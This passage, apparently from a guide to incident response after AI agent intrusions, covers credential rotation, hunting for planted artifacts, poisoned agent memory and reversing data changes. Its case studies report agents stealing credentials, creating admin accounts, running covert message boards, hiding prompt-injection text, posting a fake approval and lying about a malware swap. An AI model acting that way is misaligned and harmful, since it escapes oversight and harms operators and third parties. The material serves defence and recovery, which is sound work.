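Suppose one of the 46 credentials is a refresh token, and the agent exchanged it for a one-hour access token at 13:40. Responders revoke the refresh token at 14:00. Unless the issuer also cancels the access token, the agent can use the account until 14:40. If responders don't know when the last exchange took place, they should assume it happened just before 14:00 and that the agent has access until 15:00. The access token doesn't add to the count of 46, because it expires and nobody has to replace it, but it can extend the cleanup by up to an hour.

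Nobody can list all the tokens an agent might have made with a signing key, but replacing the key invalidates them all.

Some credentials give an agent little further access. One agent at Hugging Face obtained temporary credentials belonging to a production machine. It could read information about that machine and the pod it was using, but Kubernetes refused its broader requests. Responders can use refusals like these to shorten the list of systems to check, but the permissions the credential had at the time are a better guide. An agent might have failed to open something only because it made a mistake in the request, and another agent might have got it right.

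### What to replace first

Signing keys and administrator access come first, because whoever holds them can create new credentials and so undo the rest of the work, as agents did on OpenAI's package server on 19 July. Credentials that open stores of other secrets come next, followed by the individual secrets in those stores.

Responders also have to close the route the agent used to reach the secrets before they put new ones in the same place. In the example above, if they write 40 new secrets into the store while the agent can still open it, the agent can read those too. The same applies to temporary credentials that a compromised machine can request. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked containers throughout a cluster from requesting the cloud credentials of the machines they ran on. Before that, cancelling one set would have achieved little, since a compromised container could have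 requested another.

Closing the hole may take hours, and the signing key has to be revoked sooner than that. An organisation can follow both rules by revoking the key immediately and issuing the replacement once the hole is closed. The service will be down in between, so if it is a login system, nobody will be able to sign in. An organisation that can't accept this could first move the signing key to a clean system and issue a new one there.

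The 2026 attack on Trivy, a free security scanner that Aqua Security maintains, shows what can happen when a credential rotation goes wrong. As far as anyone knows, the attackers were people, not AI agents. In late February, they stole a privileged token from the project's automated systems. The maintainers disclosed the theft and rotated their credentials on 1 March, but on 19 March attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to code that stole secrets from anyone who ran it.

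The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), explains that they did not revoke all the credentials at once and that the rotation took a few days. During that time, an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets. The maintainers say this was possible but do not claim to have established that it happened.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation. The company found that the March rotation was "not fully comprehensive", so the attackers kept some access through credentials that were still valid. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. The maintainers needed to revoke everything together if the problem was timing, but if they had missed some credentials, a faster rotation would not have helped without a more complete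 list.

Removing the malicious releases also failed to stop the attackers. On 22 March, they published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a public library of container images, and made some of Aqua Security's internal code repositories public. The maintainers' advisory attributes the Docker Hub images to credentials compromised separately. Aqua then began revoking and rotating credentials across all its environments, more than three weeks after the first attempt.

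The failure also created work for people outside the project. The advisory told anyone who might have run a compromised version to assume that every secret their automated pipelines could reach was exposed, and to rotate those secrets immediately. Each of those users then had to trace their own chain of credentials.

### Testing that the old credentials fail

After a rotation, someone should try each old credential on every service that accepted it and confirm that the service now refuses it. A successful reply from the issuer isn't enough, for the reason already given about RFC 7009, and an administrator's screen may show a key as deleted while some servers still accept it. They should repeat the test after the longest-lived token expires.

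The tester should also check why a login was refused. A login can fail because the tester's network address is blocked, even if the old password still works. The tester can rule this out by running the same request from the same machine with the new credential. If the new credential works and the old one doesn't, the rotation probably succeeded.

GitGuardian found that 46% of the critical secrets it detected can't be tested automatically to see whether they still work, since many are passwords, private keys or custom tokens with no standard format. Before testing a password to an internal database, someone has to find out which database it belongs to. A responder who reports that "all tested credentials fail" should also say how many were not tested.

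It also helps to record the old credentials' identifiers and watch for attempts to use those credentials. A refused attempt may reveal a script that is still running or a copy of the secret that nobody knew about. More often, it will come from a legitimate program that someone forgot to update.

### Targeted and precautionary rotation

A targeted rotation covers the credentials that investigators believe the agent could have obtained, while a precautionary rotation also covers others in case the investigators are wrong. Hugging Face did both. It revoked and rotated the affected credentials and tokens, began a broader rotation of its secrets, and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

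The company did not explain the broader rotation in its disclosure, but later accounts of the intrusion suggest several good reasons for it. According to OpenAI, the agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, several public clouds, its code repositories and its messaging platform, so the problem extended beyond the clusters they had entered. They had also put encrypted copies of production secrets in public places, where other agents later downloaded and decrypted them. It was also hard to identify every stolen credential, since a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets.

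A missed credential can do serious damage even after almost all the others have been revoked. In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare left four of the thousands of leaked credentials unchanged (one service token and three service accounts), although it wrote at the time that its security team had identified "the complete scope of compromise".

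An intruder began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November, nearly four weeks after the Okta break-in. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas describe in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* how the intruder entered Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, created an account in case it lost the stolen one, and viewed 120 code repositories. It also opened tickets about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. An automated alert exposed the intruder on 23 November, and Cloudflare finished removing the intruder's access the next day.

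Staff had skipped the four credentials because they thought nobody used them. They were mistaken, but lack of use would have been a poor reason to skip them anyway. Revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, so it should be among the easiest decisions in the rotation. If a program fails after the revocation, the credential was in use, and its owner has found an error in the inventory.

Cloudflare's second response was much broader. It rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in its global network. The intruder had downloaded 76 repositories to a server inside the company. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left the network, so it assumed they had. A few contained strongly encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare rotated anyway. The main effort lasted from 27 November to 5 January and took up much of the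 technical staff's time.

Prince and colleagues do not say that the broader rotation revoked any credentials the intruder still held. The outside investigators Cloudflare hired found no activity that the company had missed, so it may have replaced most of those credentials unnecessarily. But Cloudflare didn't know that when it started, and it had just learned that its previous list was incomplete.

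The usual argument against rotating many credentials is that it causes outages. A program that still has the old secret stops working, and in a large organisation nobody may know which programs those are. A broad rotation also takes staff away from other parts of the response. If it delays replacing the most dangerous credentials, it can leave the organisation worse off than a small rotation done quickly.

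One way to decide whether to replace a credential is to compare the cost of replacing it with the chance that the agent has it multiplied by the damage the agent could do with it. If replacing a key would cost $2,000 in disruption and its misuse would cost $1 million, replacement is worthwhile when the chance that the agent has the key is above 0.2% (2,000 ÷ 1,000,000). These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but the calculation shows why it can be sensible to replace credentials that an agent probably never saw, particularly those that give broad access.

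The two kinds of rotation also call for different methods. In a precautionary rotation, where a credential shows no sign of exposure, the owner can issue a new key, let both keys work for a day, and delete the old one after every program has moved over. This avoids most outages. In a targeted rotation, where the agent read the credential, the same overlap would give the agent another day of access, so the old key should stop working at once, even if something breaks.

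### Exposed credentials that still work

Outside an emergency, owners often do not revoke exposed credentials. GitGuardian found about 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also retested secrets it had found and confirmed as valid in earlier years to see how many still worked in 2026.

| Year found | Still valid in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
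| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

About a quarter of the secrets found in 2025 had stopped working by the time of the check, compared with only about a third of those that had been public for four years. Owners who don't revoke a secret fairly soon seem to rarely do so later. GitGuardian's 2025 report found that 70% of the 2022 secrets were still active, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If both reports followed the same secrets, only about one in twelve of those still active stopped working over the following year.

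GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Some of these secrets may open only an empty test account, and the company itself warns that a valid credential isn't necessarily dangerous. The figures also leave out secrets that GitGuardian can't test automatically. Still, the figures are a rough guide to how much usable access an agent with an internet connection might find.

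According to the report, teams fail to rotate secrets because they fear production outages. GitGuardian (2026) adds in a separate announcement that security teams often lack a repeatable process for dealing with a leaked secret. The lack of a process may partly explain the fear, since a team that has never replaced a particular key can't know what will break.

Publicly leaked credentials played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 July, the agent found 14 user credentials that were already public. Agents also used a credential that was already public to store files in a stranger's account on another service. Deleting the public copies would not have disabled these credentials.

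### Revoking a stranger's token

An operator that finds a stranger's credential in its agent's transcript usually can't revoke it. Under RFC 7009, a server checks that the token was issued to the program asking to revoke it, so it should refuse a request from anyone else. The operator might be able to log in with the token and cancel it from the account's settings, but that would mean entering the account without permission, as the agent did, and might break the law.

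A token's owner can revoke it but may be hard to identify. Many tokens are random strings that don't name their owner, and an account may belong to someone who stopped checking the associated email years ago. The issuer is often easier to find, because many companies begin their tokens with a recognisable prefix. The issuer can look up the owner in its records and cancel the token even if the owner never replies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face directly about the credentials in its agents' files.

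Some issuers have made revocation easier. GitHub automatically revokes its own personal access tokens when it finds them in public code. It also scans for tokens from other companies that have registered their token formats, and notifies the issuer, which decides what to do. Anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token elsewhere can submit it for revocation through a public interface, without owning the account, and GitHub then notifies the owner. Someone could use this to revoke a token that its owner still needs, but they would already have to possess the token, and they could do much more harm by using it.

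Some issuers restrict a leaked credential instead of cancelling it. When Amazon learns that a customer's access key is public, it may limit what the key can do and ask the customer to replace it. The customer's programs mostly keep running, and an intruder can no longer take some of the most damaging actions. But the key still works for other purposes, so an operator that has reported a leaked key should not assume that the problem is over.

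If no such scheme exists, the operator should write to the issuer's security contact. The issuer will probably need the full token to find the account, so the operator should use a private channel, not a public bug tracker. The operator should also explain when and where the agent obtained the token and what it did with it, because the owner will need to check the account for changes as well as replace the token. Once investigators no longer need the operator's own spare copies, the operator should delete them. Transcripts and preserved files can hold hundreds of other people's secrets, and any that remain valid put their owners at risk for as long as the operator keeps them.

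## Finding what the agent planted

Revoking credentials leaves planted artifacts in place, and some of them keep working. An account the agent created has its own password, which will not be on any list of stolen ones. A script already running on a company's server may not need a credential to continue.

### Where to look

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes three free catalogues that responders can use as checklists. ATT&CK lists techniques that intruders have used, including those for persistence (keeping access after a restart or a password change). Its persistence techniques cover traditional hiding places, such as new accounts, scheduled jobs, server plugins and altered container images. ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems, and includes poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. D3FEND catalogues defences, including eviction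 techniques for credentials, running processes, and objects such as files.

One artifact may need all three kinds of eviction. The script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched commands from a public dataset was a running process, but such a script may also have a file on disk and a token for uploading its results. On Linux, a program that is already running continues after its file is deleted, and a scheduled job can restart a stopped program if the file is still there.

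The list below combines the catalogues with artifacts from 2026. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's technical report. The tunnels come from *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, iTnews' account of AISI's technical report, and the bug report comes from SC Media.

| Place | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | New users, new administrators, long-lived tokens | Two administrator-level users on OpenAI's package server |
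| Scheduled jobs and background programs | Timers, startup scripts, unfamiliar running programs | The script that fetched commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Plugins | Add-ons that run inside a larger program | Plugins that let agents run commands on the package server |
| Cached packages and images | Stored copies that differ from the originals | A substitute container image under a trusted name |
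| Containers and load balancers | Containers with access to the whole machine; new public routes to private services | Privileged pods and public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud |
| Public repositories and hosted apps | New repositories, branches and version labels; small web apps | Two apps on Hugging Face that relayed agents' web requests |
| Webhooks and tunnels | Addresses that a service contacts automatically; links that expose a private machine to the internet | Tunnels that agents opened in five of AISI's runs |
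| Memory and instruction files | Saved notes, project instructions, hidden text | A bug report with hidden instructions for a developer's coding agent |

Some of these artifacts are outside the machines that responders would think to examine. A load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across several servers, exists as a setting in a cloud account, so it remains even if every server behind it is replaced. Other artifacts are in strangers' accounts. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, agents used publicly exposed tokens to put a small relay app on Hugging Face, then used it to deploy a second one under another account. OpenAI's network records showed the requests, but a search of its own servers would not have found the apps.

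An agent can also add to something that already exists. One GPT-5.6 agent attached a new version label to a collection of container images that belonged to a user of another storage service. A search for new collections would have missed the label.

### Four ways to search

The most thorough method is to compare the system with a known-good baseline, which lists the files, accounts and settings that should be there, with a short fingerprint of each file's contents. Responders investigate every difference, and they can do this without knowing anything about the agent.

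The comparison misses any artifact that is already in the baseline. OpenAI's agents wrote their first known file to the package server on 20 April, eleven weeks before responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. A backup from June would have contained some of the agents' notes, so the comparison would have missed them. Caches are also hard to compare with a baseline because their contents change whenever someone requests a new package. The substitute image had the correct name but the wrong contents, so responders would have had to compare the cached copy with the original at its source.

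Searching by the account that created an object is quicker. Most services record this, so responders can list everything a particular account created. This works well for a GitHub account the agent invented, because there is no legitimate activity to sort through, but badly when agents share an identity. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server, so the account name could not show which agent had acted, or whether it had left a message or used the server normally.

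The method also misses anything an agent made under someone else's name. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack*, an analysis by outside researchers, describes changes to a public repository that Hugging Face staff owned. The researchers believe agents made the changes with a stolen staff token. They also attribute three accounts to the agents, beyond the two that investigators already knew about. A search limited to those two would have missed the other three and the changes to the staff repository.

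Searching by time window doesn't depend on names. Responders list everything that changed between the agent's first and last known actions, whoever appears to have changed it. On a busy system, most of the results will be legitimate. The window can also be too narrow. A search covering only the July intrusion would have missed the relay apps from May, which OpenAI has not linked to that intrusion. iTnews reports that AISI looked beyond its own three-day incident by scanning around 40,000 older transcripts.

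The window should also extend past the end of the last run, because a program like the one METR found posting to the agents' message board can keep running after its agent stops. It should end when responders cut off the network, or later if the agent left anything running elsewhere.

Searching for known indicators means looking for specific traces, such as a filename, a web address or a file's fingerprint. Hugging Face also extracted indicators when it ran language models over its log. A computer can check thousands of machines for an indicator in minutes, but this search finds only traces that responders have seen before.

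Searching for a known tool's fingerprint has a serious limitation when agents constantly rewrite their tools. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examined two public repositories that the agents used for storage. In material uploaded over about eight and a half hours, it found dozens of separately named families of tools and four different programs for controlling compromised machines. A fingerprint of one would not have matched the others. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack* found that the marker at the start of the agents' encrypted files and the pattern of filenames both differed between versions.

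Rules based on behaviour are harder to evade by renaming a file. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to rules that detect activities such as harvesting credentials. But these rules detect only activity, so they will not find an unused account or a note that no agent has read yet.

Combining the methods makes sense because one find often provides the starting point for another search. The outside researchers began with a public dataset of Hugging Face statistics that had automatically captured some of the agents' scripts. The scripts led them to accounts and to the staff repository, where they found a file of stolen credentials and other data. They then worked with Hugging Face to remove keys that were still public.

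Responders should also look for copies of anything they find. Hugging Face had sent all the files in HiddenLayer's two repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still get them after the intrusion ended. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects in the repositories but could retrieve only 510, so it knew that the other 34 had existed but not what they contained.

### Cleaning a machine or rebuilding it

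Responders can clean a machine by removing each artifact they have found, or rebuild it by replacing everything on it with fresh software from a trusted source. Cleaning causes less disruption, but it leaves behind any artifact that responders missed, while a rebuild removes those too. Suppose an agent left ten artifacts on a server, and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will find all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

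OpenAI's first cleanup of its package server shows the advantage of replacing a server. OpenAI's timeline lists two administrator-level users that agents created nine minutes apart on 26 June, but its account of what responders found on 5 July mentions only one unauthorised user. The responders may have known about both. Because OpenAI switched to a freshly initialised server on 6 July, it didn't need them to have found every account.

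Responders should normally rebuild the machine if the agent had administrator control of it. Anyone with that control can alter the tools that list files and running programs, so a search from inside the machine may give false results.

An incident report summarised in SecuriTricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) shows how a cleanup can fail. Someone used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a compromised Linux machine. Codex helped stop some of the malicious programs, but the intruders had several other ways to keep their access and went on stealing credentials. Codex's commands also resembled the intruders' techniques, which set off security alerts and made the investigation harder. Security monitoring software was installed only partway through the compromise, so investigators had a limited record of what happened earlier.

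Rebuilding a machine doesn't remove artifacts elsewhere, and it can bring old ones back if responders copy data from the compromised machine. Restoring altered data is a separate task. A cache is best left empty and refilled from the original sources, because the old one may contain an image or package the agent substituted.

The intruder may also return. On 8 July, for example, agents started a new message board on OpenAI's replacement server. OpenAI had blocked the earlier route to administrator access, but according to METR, agents could post messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages.

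After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI used both approaches. It removed the footholds it knew about and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, then started rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It eventually removed the package server from that research environment. Cleaning first limits the damage that known artifacts can do during a rebuild, which may take days. Responders can't rebuild a public platform such as GitHub, so there they have to rely on a thorough search.

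### Notes and instructions for other agents

Some artifacts contain no malicious code and do harm only by influencing another agent that reads them. An agent left the first known note on OpenAI's package server on 12 May, during a training run. It needed a file it could not reach, guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have it, and asked for an upload. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own.

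Agents left their early notes in text files, but on the rebuilt server they put messages in directory names instead. METR reproduces one long name that contains the recipient, the sender and a request for technical details, with underscores between the words. A search of every file's contents would miss messages like this, so responders would have to list the directories and check their names for messages.

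The copy of the main board that OpenAI gave METR had about 1.2 million entries, which held the 70,000 or so messages and files. There were also smaller boards, including one that agents set up about five hours before the main one. Deleting messages individually would have been slow, and agents could have replaced them in the meantime. OpenAI instead disabled the package repositories that agents were using for messages.

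*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives another reason to close the channel as well as delete what is on it. The study recreated the start of the incident with a group of agents, half of which had tasks they could not finish. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, and a rule against using the board did not prevent this. The study recommends keeping shared services out of sandboxes.

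AISI's agents left their notes on public websites. One posted messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. iTnews reports that an agent published its own GitHub credentials so that others could use them. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the agent put its access token in a public Gist, a GitHub page for sharing text or code. Responders have to delete the page, revoke the token and close the account.

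Willison's description of a diagram from AISI's technical report includes another note, a fake bot message meant for the next AI agent to read. It falsely stated that the malicious contribution had been approved and was awaiting merging. An agent that believed this might have merged the contribution. A scan for malicious code would have missed the message, because it contained none.

The hidden instructions were harder to see. The agent had opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, on a second project by the same developer. SC Media reports that the agent hid text in the issue to manipulate the developer's coding agent. The student who had warned about the malicious contribution found the issue while investigating it further. Responders who examined only the first project would have missed the issue.

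A web page can contain text that a browser does not display but an AI agent still reads, so responders need to search the page's source. Much of the hidden text they find will be harmless. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub, classified 43 items as attacks and 1,519 as projects directing their own AI tools, or about 35 for every attack. Some legitimate instructions look alarming, such as an automated message telling a project's AI reviewer that it "must execute" a command. The study also found that the attackers were not using throwaway accounts, so an author's long account history is not enough reason to dismiss hidden text.

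AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. Removal also has to cover earlier versions. iTnews reports that when the student identified the malware, the agent replaced it with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. A project's history may preserve both variants. GitHub can also email the text of a new issue to people who follow a project, and deleting the issue doesn't delete those emails.

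Responders should also find out which agents read the instructions before the instructions were removed, then check what those agents did next. If responders use a language model to sort through the notes, they should not give it any tools that could carry out instructions it finds in them.

### Poisoned memory

Many agents save information between sessions, either in text files or in a database they can search. An outsider or another agent can poison this memory by getting false information or unwanted instructions into it. Deleting the web page that supplied an instruction does not remove the agent's note of it, and that note can influence every later session that loads it.

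Research in 2025 showed that an attacker can plant content in an agent's memory without direct access to it. Dong and colleagues described MINJA, an attack that uses carefully designed questions. The agent stores the exchanges, then retrieves them when another user asks something similar. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious web page could insert instructions into the summary an agent wrote at the end of a session. The agent then followed those instructions in later sessions.

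Companies have tried a milder version of this on the public. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had used more than 50 prompts to try to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source, often through a "Summarize with AI" button on a website.

To clean a poisoned memory, responders first stop the agent from reading or writing it and save a copy as evidence. They then remove the poisoned entry and anything the agent derived from it. Suppose an agent saves one poisoned note on Monday and writes 60 more notes by Friday, nine of them after reading the first. Deleting only the original leaves nine notes that may repeat its contents. Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory removes all ten, but also discards 51 good notes. If the system records which notes the agent read before writing each new one, responders can delete only those ten.

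Without such a record, derived notes can be hard to recognise, because agents rewrite what they remember. NeuralTrust describes a related problem from AISI's technical report. When a long-running agent summarises its earlier reasoning to save space, a suspicion that it is dealing with a real person can become a firm statement that the person is part of the simulation. An agent could reword a poisoned note in the same way, and a search for the original text would then miss it.

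A-MemGuard, a defence proposed in 2025, compares the conclusions an agent would draw from several related notes and looks for one that differs from the rest. This could help when there is no record of each note's source. It would probably work less well if most of the related notes came from the same poisoned note. When responders can't separate good notes from bad and have no clean copy, the safest option is to erase the whole memory.

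### Effects left in a model

Training can preserve the effects of an agent's actions in the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make whatever succeeded more likely. If an agent succeeds by using an unauthorised message board, training can make the model more likely to look for one next time, and searching files or accounts won't reveal that tendency.

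OpenAI says it trained the agents behind the 8 July board while the earlier board and unintended internet access were available. It reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the package server a more obvious place to leave messages.

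It is unclear how much the earlier board contributed. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the unauthorised messages began when the models generalised from that training. The agents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* coordinated on a board that nobody had told them to use, and they must have used other models, since OpenAI never released this one. Removing one model might therefore reduce the problem but not end it.

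Developers cannot reliably delete a single tendency from a model's weights. They can train the model further to discourage the behaviour, withdraw the model, or return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the problem began. To choose a checkpoint, they need to know when that was. At OpenAI, the first known note was from May, but agents had written a file to the package server in April, and they had also learned to probe their surroundings in other training tasks.

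A developer that withdraws a model also has to find all its checkpoints and derivatives. Researchers may have copied a checkpoint, continued training it for another purpose, or used its output to train a different model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives, but it did not shut down the low-traffic version, another checkpoint from the same family, until 29 July. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. A record of where each checkpoint came from and who copied it would make this search easier, particularly for copies used too rarely to attract attention.

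### When an artifact has disappeared

Responders may find a record of an artifact that no longer exists. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July lists the deletion of agent-created pods and storage volumes at 17:11 UTC, 26 minutes before responders started to stop the ExploitGym runs. It does not record who deleted the pods. An agent may have done it, either to tidy up or to hide its work. Responders had received an alert about five hours earlier, so one of them may have deleted the pods before the wider shutdown began.

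Early on 20 July, after the deletion, responders terminated more pods that agents had created, so either some had survived or agents had made new ones. Someone who checked only the first group of pods could have concluded that the cleanup was finished.

Artifacts can also disappear as part of their normal operation. One script that the outside researchers recovered from Hugging Face would run for about six hours and then exit. HiddenLayer found that an agent had stopped its own background program and then started a new copy, so a responder who looked between the two would have found nothing running.

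An artifact's effects may outlast it, as with the deleted branch at Hugging Face. Shortly after 16:35 on 19 July, an agent-created pod mounted a copy of a server's disk. If that pod was in the group that disappeared at 17:11, it lost access to the disk when it was deleted, but any secrets an agent had already read from the disk still needed replacing. The inventory entry for a missing artifact should therefore include the times it appeared and disappeared.

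## Reversing changes to data and systems

Deleting what an agent planted does not restore data that the agent altered or deleted. Responders can reverse such changes by restoring a snapshot (a copy of the system from before the change), applying the inverse operation, taking a compensating action, or undoing the change selectively, which means working out what the data would be now if the agent had never touched it.

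These methods can give different results even for a tiny change. Suppose an agent cuts the price of a product in an online shop from 100 to 80 at 09:00. At 10:00 a customer buys 3 units and pays 240. At 11:00 a clerk unaware of the agent sets the price to 90. Responders discover the cut at noon, and their latest snapshot is from 08:00.

| Method | Price afterwards | The order | Work left for people |
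|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot | 100 | Lost | Re-enter the order and the clerk's edit |
| Apply the inverse (write 100) | 100 | Kept at 240 | Notice that the clerk's price has gone |
| Take a compensating action | 90 | Kept at 240 | Work out the 60 undercharged and decide who pays it |
| Undo selectively | 90 | Kept, with a difference of 60 flagged | Decide who pays the 60 |

Compensation and selective undo produce the same price, but with compensation, someone has to notice the clerk's edit and calculate the 60. Selective undo does both automatically if the right software was already running when the agent made the change.

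### Snapshots and inverse operations

Responders can restore a snapshot if they know when the agent started, even if they don't know what it did. This removes changes that nobody has found, but it also removes all legitimate work done since the snapshot. Restoring a snapshot is a good choice when the agent damaged a lot of data, the snapshot is recent, and people have done little work since.

If responders saved a copy of the storage before making repairs, they can use it to recover orders and edits made after the snapshot. If only a few records were damaged, they can instead load the snapshot on a separate machine and copy back just those records. This would suit a case like the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user account.

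An inverse operation changes only what the agent changed. Responders might re-enable a security setting, remove a permission or restore an old price. They need a record of the prior state, and they should check that the current value is still the one the agent left. Suppose the agent cut a price from 100 to 80. If the price is still 80, responders can safely restore it to 100. If it is now 90, somebody has changed it since, and they should ask before overwriting it.

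Reversing the amount of a change is often safer than restoring the old value. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, an agent adds one by mistake, and two customers then book seats. Restoring the value to 40 would drop the two customers from the count, whereas subtracting one gives the correct total of 42. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, similarly reverts a change by adding a new one with the opposite effect. If someone has since edited the same lines, Git stops so that a person can resolve the conflict.

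### Compensating actions and sagas

The usual model for compensation comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Some transactions run for hours and can lock records that shorter transactions need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between.

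Each step in a saga has a compensating transaction. If the saga fails at step 4, the database runs the compensating transactions for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. For a trip booking, that might mean refunding a card, then cancelling a hotel room, then cancelling a flight.

A compensating transaction does not always return everything to its prior state, because other people can see each step as soon as it finishes. Cancelling a flight booking makes the seat available again, but another traveller may already have found the flight full and booked with a different airline.

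An agent's run is a bit like a saga, a sequence of database transactions, but without the compensating transactions that would undo each step. Responders have to write those afterwards, and they should usually work backwards through the inventory. If an agent created a folder, shared it with an outsider and then moved a company's files into it, deleting the folder first could destroy the files. Responders should move the files back, end the sharing, and only then delete the folder.

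Compensation is most useful when an action has had effects outside the database, such as a payment or a delivery. Course notes from the University of Washington give the examples of cancelling orders after the 2010 Flash Crash (a sudden stock market fall) and offering free credit monitoring after a university data breach. Credit monitoring reduces the harm that the stolen data might cause, although it does not reverse anything.

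In the price example, the shop could ask the customer for another 60 or accept the loss. Accepting the loss is probably better, since the customer bought at the advertised price and trying to collect the money could cost more than 60.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Restoring a snapshot would be much more attractive if responders could then add back the legitimate work done since it was taken. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system that does this for an email server. It first rewinds all the server's stored data, including the operating system, to an earlier snapshot. The operator then makes repairs, and the system replays what users did after the snapshot. Before the replay, the operator can also delete entries from the list of users' actions, and could use this step to leave out an agent's actions.

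A program in front of the server records each user operation as a "verb", of which the email system has 13. A verb describes what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than which bytes changed on the disk, because replaying the bytes would copy the old damage over the repairs. Email programs may identify a message by its position in a folder, which changes when an earlier message disappears, so the system gives every message a permanent identifier that verbs can still use after a repair.

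If the shop had a system like this, the operator could rewind to 08:00, delete the agent's price cut and replay the rest. The order would come to 300, and the clerk's edit would still set the price to 90.

A replay can produce results that differ from what users have already seen, so the email system records what it showed them and compares the two. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user deleted a message after reading something that the replay changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

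Brown and Patterson tested the system with 30 minutes of simulated peak traffic from 10,000 users. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, mainly because the storage equipment could not restore an old snapshot without destroying newer ones, so the system had to copy files. The equipment's own restore function took about eight seconds. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the operations had originally arrived, so a week of traffic at the same load would take more than five days to replay. The log would need about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users.

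These tests measured the system's overhead. Brown and Patterson left it to a later study to determine whether the system helps real operators recover from mistakes.

### Retro and the action history graph

Replaying a week of work is wasteful if the agent changed only one file. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, which repeats only the work that the unwanted change affected.

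While a computer runs normally, Retro records an action history graph. The graph contains data objects, such as files, and actors, such as running programs. Each action links the objects it read to the objects it changed. Retro also saves periodic checkpoints, which are copies of files as they were at a particular time. It uses these records to repair the machine as follows:

1. An administrator identifies the attacker's first action, restarts the machine, and tells Retro which action to undo.
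2. Retro replaces the action with a harmless one. For example, it replaces an unwanted write with a write of zero bytes.
3. It returns everything the action changed to an earlier checkpoint.
4. It finds the next action that read or wrote any of the objects under repair.
5. If that action would read the same data as before, and Retro does not need it to rebuild a file, Retro skips it.
6. Otherwise, Retro returns the action's inputs and outputs to their earlier state and runs the action again. Those objects are then under repair too.
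7. Retro repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches the present.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker, Eve, who adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. An administrator later adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Retro restores the old password file, leaves out Eve's change, and adds Alice's account again.

Alice's login is harder to handle because it read the password file, which has now changed. Retro cannot repeat the whole login without Alice's computer, which would have to agree on new encryption keys. But Retro can treat a single function as a separate action, so it repeats only the function that looked up Alice's entry. The result is the same as before, so Retro leaves the rest of her session alone.

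The system had assigned Alice's user number after Eve's, so without Eve's account, Alice would have received a different number and Retro would have had to repeat her entire session. To avoid this, the researchers changed the account-creation step to try the original number first. An agent's change can affect later work through coincidences like this, even if nobody relied on the change.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. Two were real attacks recorded on a machine they had left open to intruders, two they designed to be difficult, and six came from tests of an earlier recovery system called Taser. Retro repaired the damage from all ten. Six repairs needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo some work by hand.

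Checking whether inputs had changed greatly reduced the repair work. In a real attack that changed a password, Retro repaired one process and four files, compared with the 430 processes and 274 files it would have repaired without the check. But the check did not help when an attacker replaced the program that handled remote logins, because every later session depended on the attacker's program. The administrator would have had to repeat each session by hand, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge would not be practical on a real system.

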